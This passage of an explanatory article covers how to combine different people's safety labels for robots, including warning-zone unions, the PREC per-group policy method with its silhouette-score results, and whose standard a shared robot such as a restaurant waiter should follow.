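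The check is practical because the two people don't need to label the same clips, provided their clips come from the same policy and conditions. But it compares only where people stop the robot, so it can miss a difference in how often they do. If one labeller overlooks half of the dangerous flights at random, that labeller's remaining stops will still be in the usual places, and the two sets of labels will probably pass.

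Pooling labels from people with different standards can leave a minority unprotected, because the limit on misses applies to the average. If a cautious guest provides one in ten of the stops and ε is 10 per cent, the alarm could miss every run that this guest would stop and stay within its limit. Separate zones give each person their own guarantee, but each zone has fewer examples. With 50 pooled stops, the lowest possible ε is about 2 per cent, compared with 3.8 per cent in each of two zones with 25 stops.

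Combining the zones into a union protects everyone, but at the cost of more false alarms. In the drift example, the union runs from 0.1 to 3.0 metres, so it would go off on flights that the first labeller considers perfectly normal. The cost grows as more labellers join. Suppose each person's zone causes a false alarm on 10 per cent of the runs that everyone considers safe. The share of those runs with a false alarm then depends on how much the zones' errors overlap:

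| Number of labellers | Same false alarms | Independent false alarms | No false alarms in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 10% | 19% | 20% |
| 3 | 10% | 27% | 30% |
| 5 | 10% | 41% | 50% |
| 10 | 10% | 65% | 100% |

Feldman and colleagues report no trial of the check with two or more people.

### One policy for each group of users

A team could also group people with similar standards and train a policy for each group. Kim and colleagues tested this with 30 scripted users in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (July 2026). They argue that one shared policy neglects minorities, while a policy for each person requires too many labels and is hard to validate. In the United States, for example, medical exoskeletons need software validation, risk analysis and clinical evaluation, which would be a heavy burden if every patient's device behaved differently.

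Their method, PREC, first uses everyone's recordings, without the labels, to learn how the robot moves. The team chooses how many groups to divide the users into, and each group gets a model that predicts whether its members would label a clip "good" or "bad". PREC puts each user in the group whose model best predicts their labels, then retrains each model mainly on its own members' labels. It repeats these steps eight times and then trains one policy per group.

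The researchers tested the grouping on four simulated walking and running robots, with 50 labels per user. They measured the result with a silhouette score, which ranges from −1 to 1. A high score means that members of a group value similar things and differ clearly from members of the nearest other group. It does not give the share of users in the correct group. The scores are averages across the four robots:

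| Number of groups | PREC | Best alternative | Random groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 0.53 | −0.08 |
| 5 | 0.54 | 0.27 | −0.22 |

PREC had almost no advantage with two groups but a large one with five. A likely reason is that the alternatives first estimate each user's preferences separately, which is difficult with only 50 labels, while PREC combines labels from similar users as it forms the groups.

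With the scripted labelling errors added, PREC's policies still generally suited users better than the alternatives did, both on average and for the least satisfied 30 per cent. The researchers don't report silhouette scores for the noisy labels, so the test doesn't show how often noise puts someone in the wrong group.

Grouping doesn't guarantee that everyone gets a suitable policy. On the four-legged Ant robot, users' average satisfaction was 0.47 out of 1, but it was 0.17 among the least satisfied 30 per cent. This may be partly because it was hard to train a good policy for that robot.

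A clip could also lose points for stability and still be "good" because the robot moved at the right speed, but a safety limit shouldn't allow that trade. The scripted users shared one threshold and differed only in how much they valued each quality, so the study doesn't test whether PREC can separate guests who all care about distance but have different limits. Kim and colleagues leave tests with real people and physical robots to future work.

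### Whose standard should the robot follow?

A robot waiter that passes between two guests can't follow a separate policy for each. The team has to choose whose standard applies, and it can't use statistics to decide.

One option is to let the person near the robot decide, since they would be the one hurt or frightened. Feldman and colleagues note that some people may tolerate faster drones nearby than others. According to *SensHRPS* (2025), comfortable distances vary so much with a robot's size, movement, expression and social role that they are hard to generalise. The person's role matters too. In a medical evacuation experiment, *Integrating Perceptions* (2025) found that bystanders felt safer than people waiting for a robot to evacuate them. But the person nearby, especially a child, may not recognise the danger, and a passer-by won't have labelled any videos beforehand.

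Following the most cautious person ensures that the robot doesn't ignore a danger only one person noticed. Oesterling and colleagues similarly suggest adding the rules of underrepresented groups to those of the majority for chatbots, so that an objection from any group counts. The union of warning zones does the same for a robot. However, one mistaken or unusually anxious labeller could then stop the robot for everyone. Too much caution can also cause harm, for example if a rescue robot won't approach an injured person.

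A majority vote prevents one person from deciding for everyone and reduces the effect of independent mistakes. But it can overrule the people most at risk. For example, if most guests are standing, they may accept a robot carrying hot soup at the height of a wheelchair user's face. For most demographic groups, Oesterling and colleagues found rules that identify chatbot replies the group considered unsafe but the overall majority considered safe. A system trained only on the majority's labels would not learn those objections.

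Trained experts may know of dangers other people can't see, such as how far a loaded robot travels after it brakes. They are also less likely to misunderstand the task. But knowing braking distances doesn't qualify them to decide how much unease a guest should have to accept. Oesterling and colleagues treated expert labels as the reference, yet thought some people had reasonable grounds to disagree when the experts accepted a chatbot's change of subject.

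A written standard applies equally to everyone, and outsiders can check whether the robot meets it. This matters for products that need approval, such as the exoskeletons that Kim and colleagues discuss. But someone has to choose the limits, and *SensHRPS* gives reason to doubt that one comfortable distance would suit every setting. Written categories can also leave out people's concerns. In Wang and colleagues' study, people's comments described fear, distress and other concerns that the official categories didn't cover.

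Whose verdict should count depends partly on what "unsafe" means. Expert judgement and tests are a better guide than a guest's opinion to how badly a collision would injure someone, but the guest knows better whether a close pass is frightening. A restaurant could therefore use the robot's braking tests to set a minimum distance that nobody can waive, and let guests ask for more. If two guests at the same table ask for different distances, the robot could keep to the larger one at that table only.
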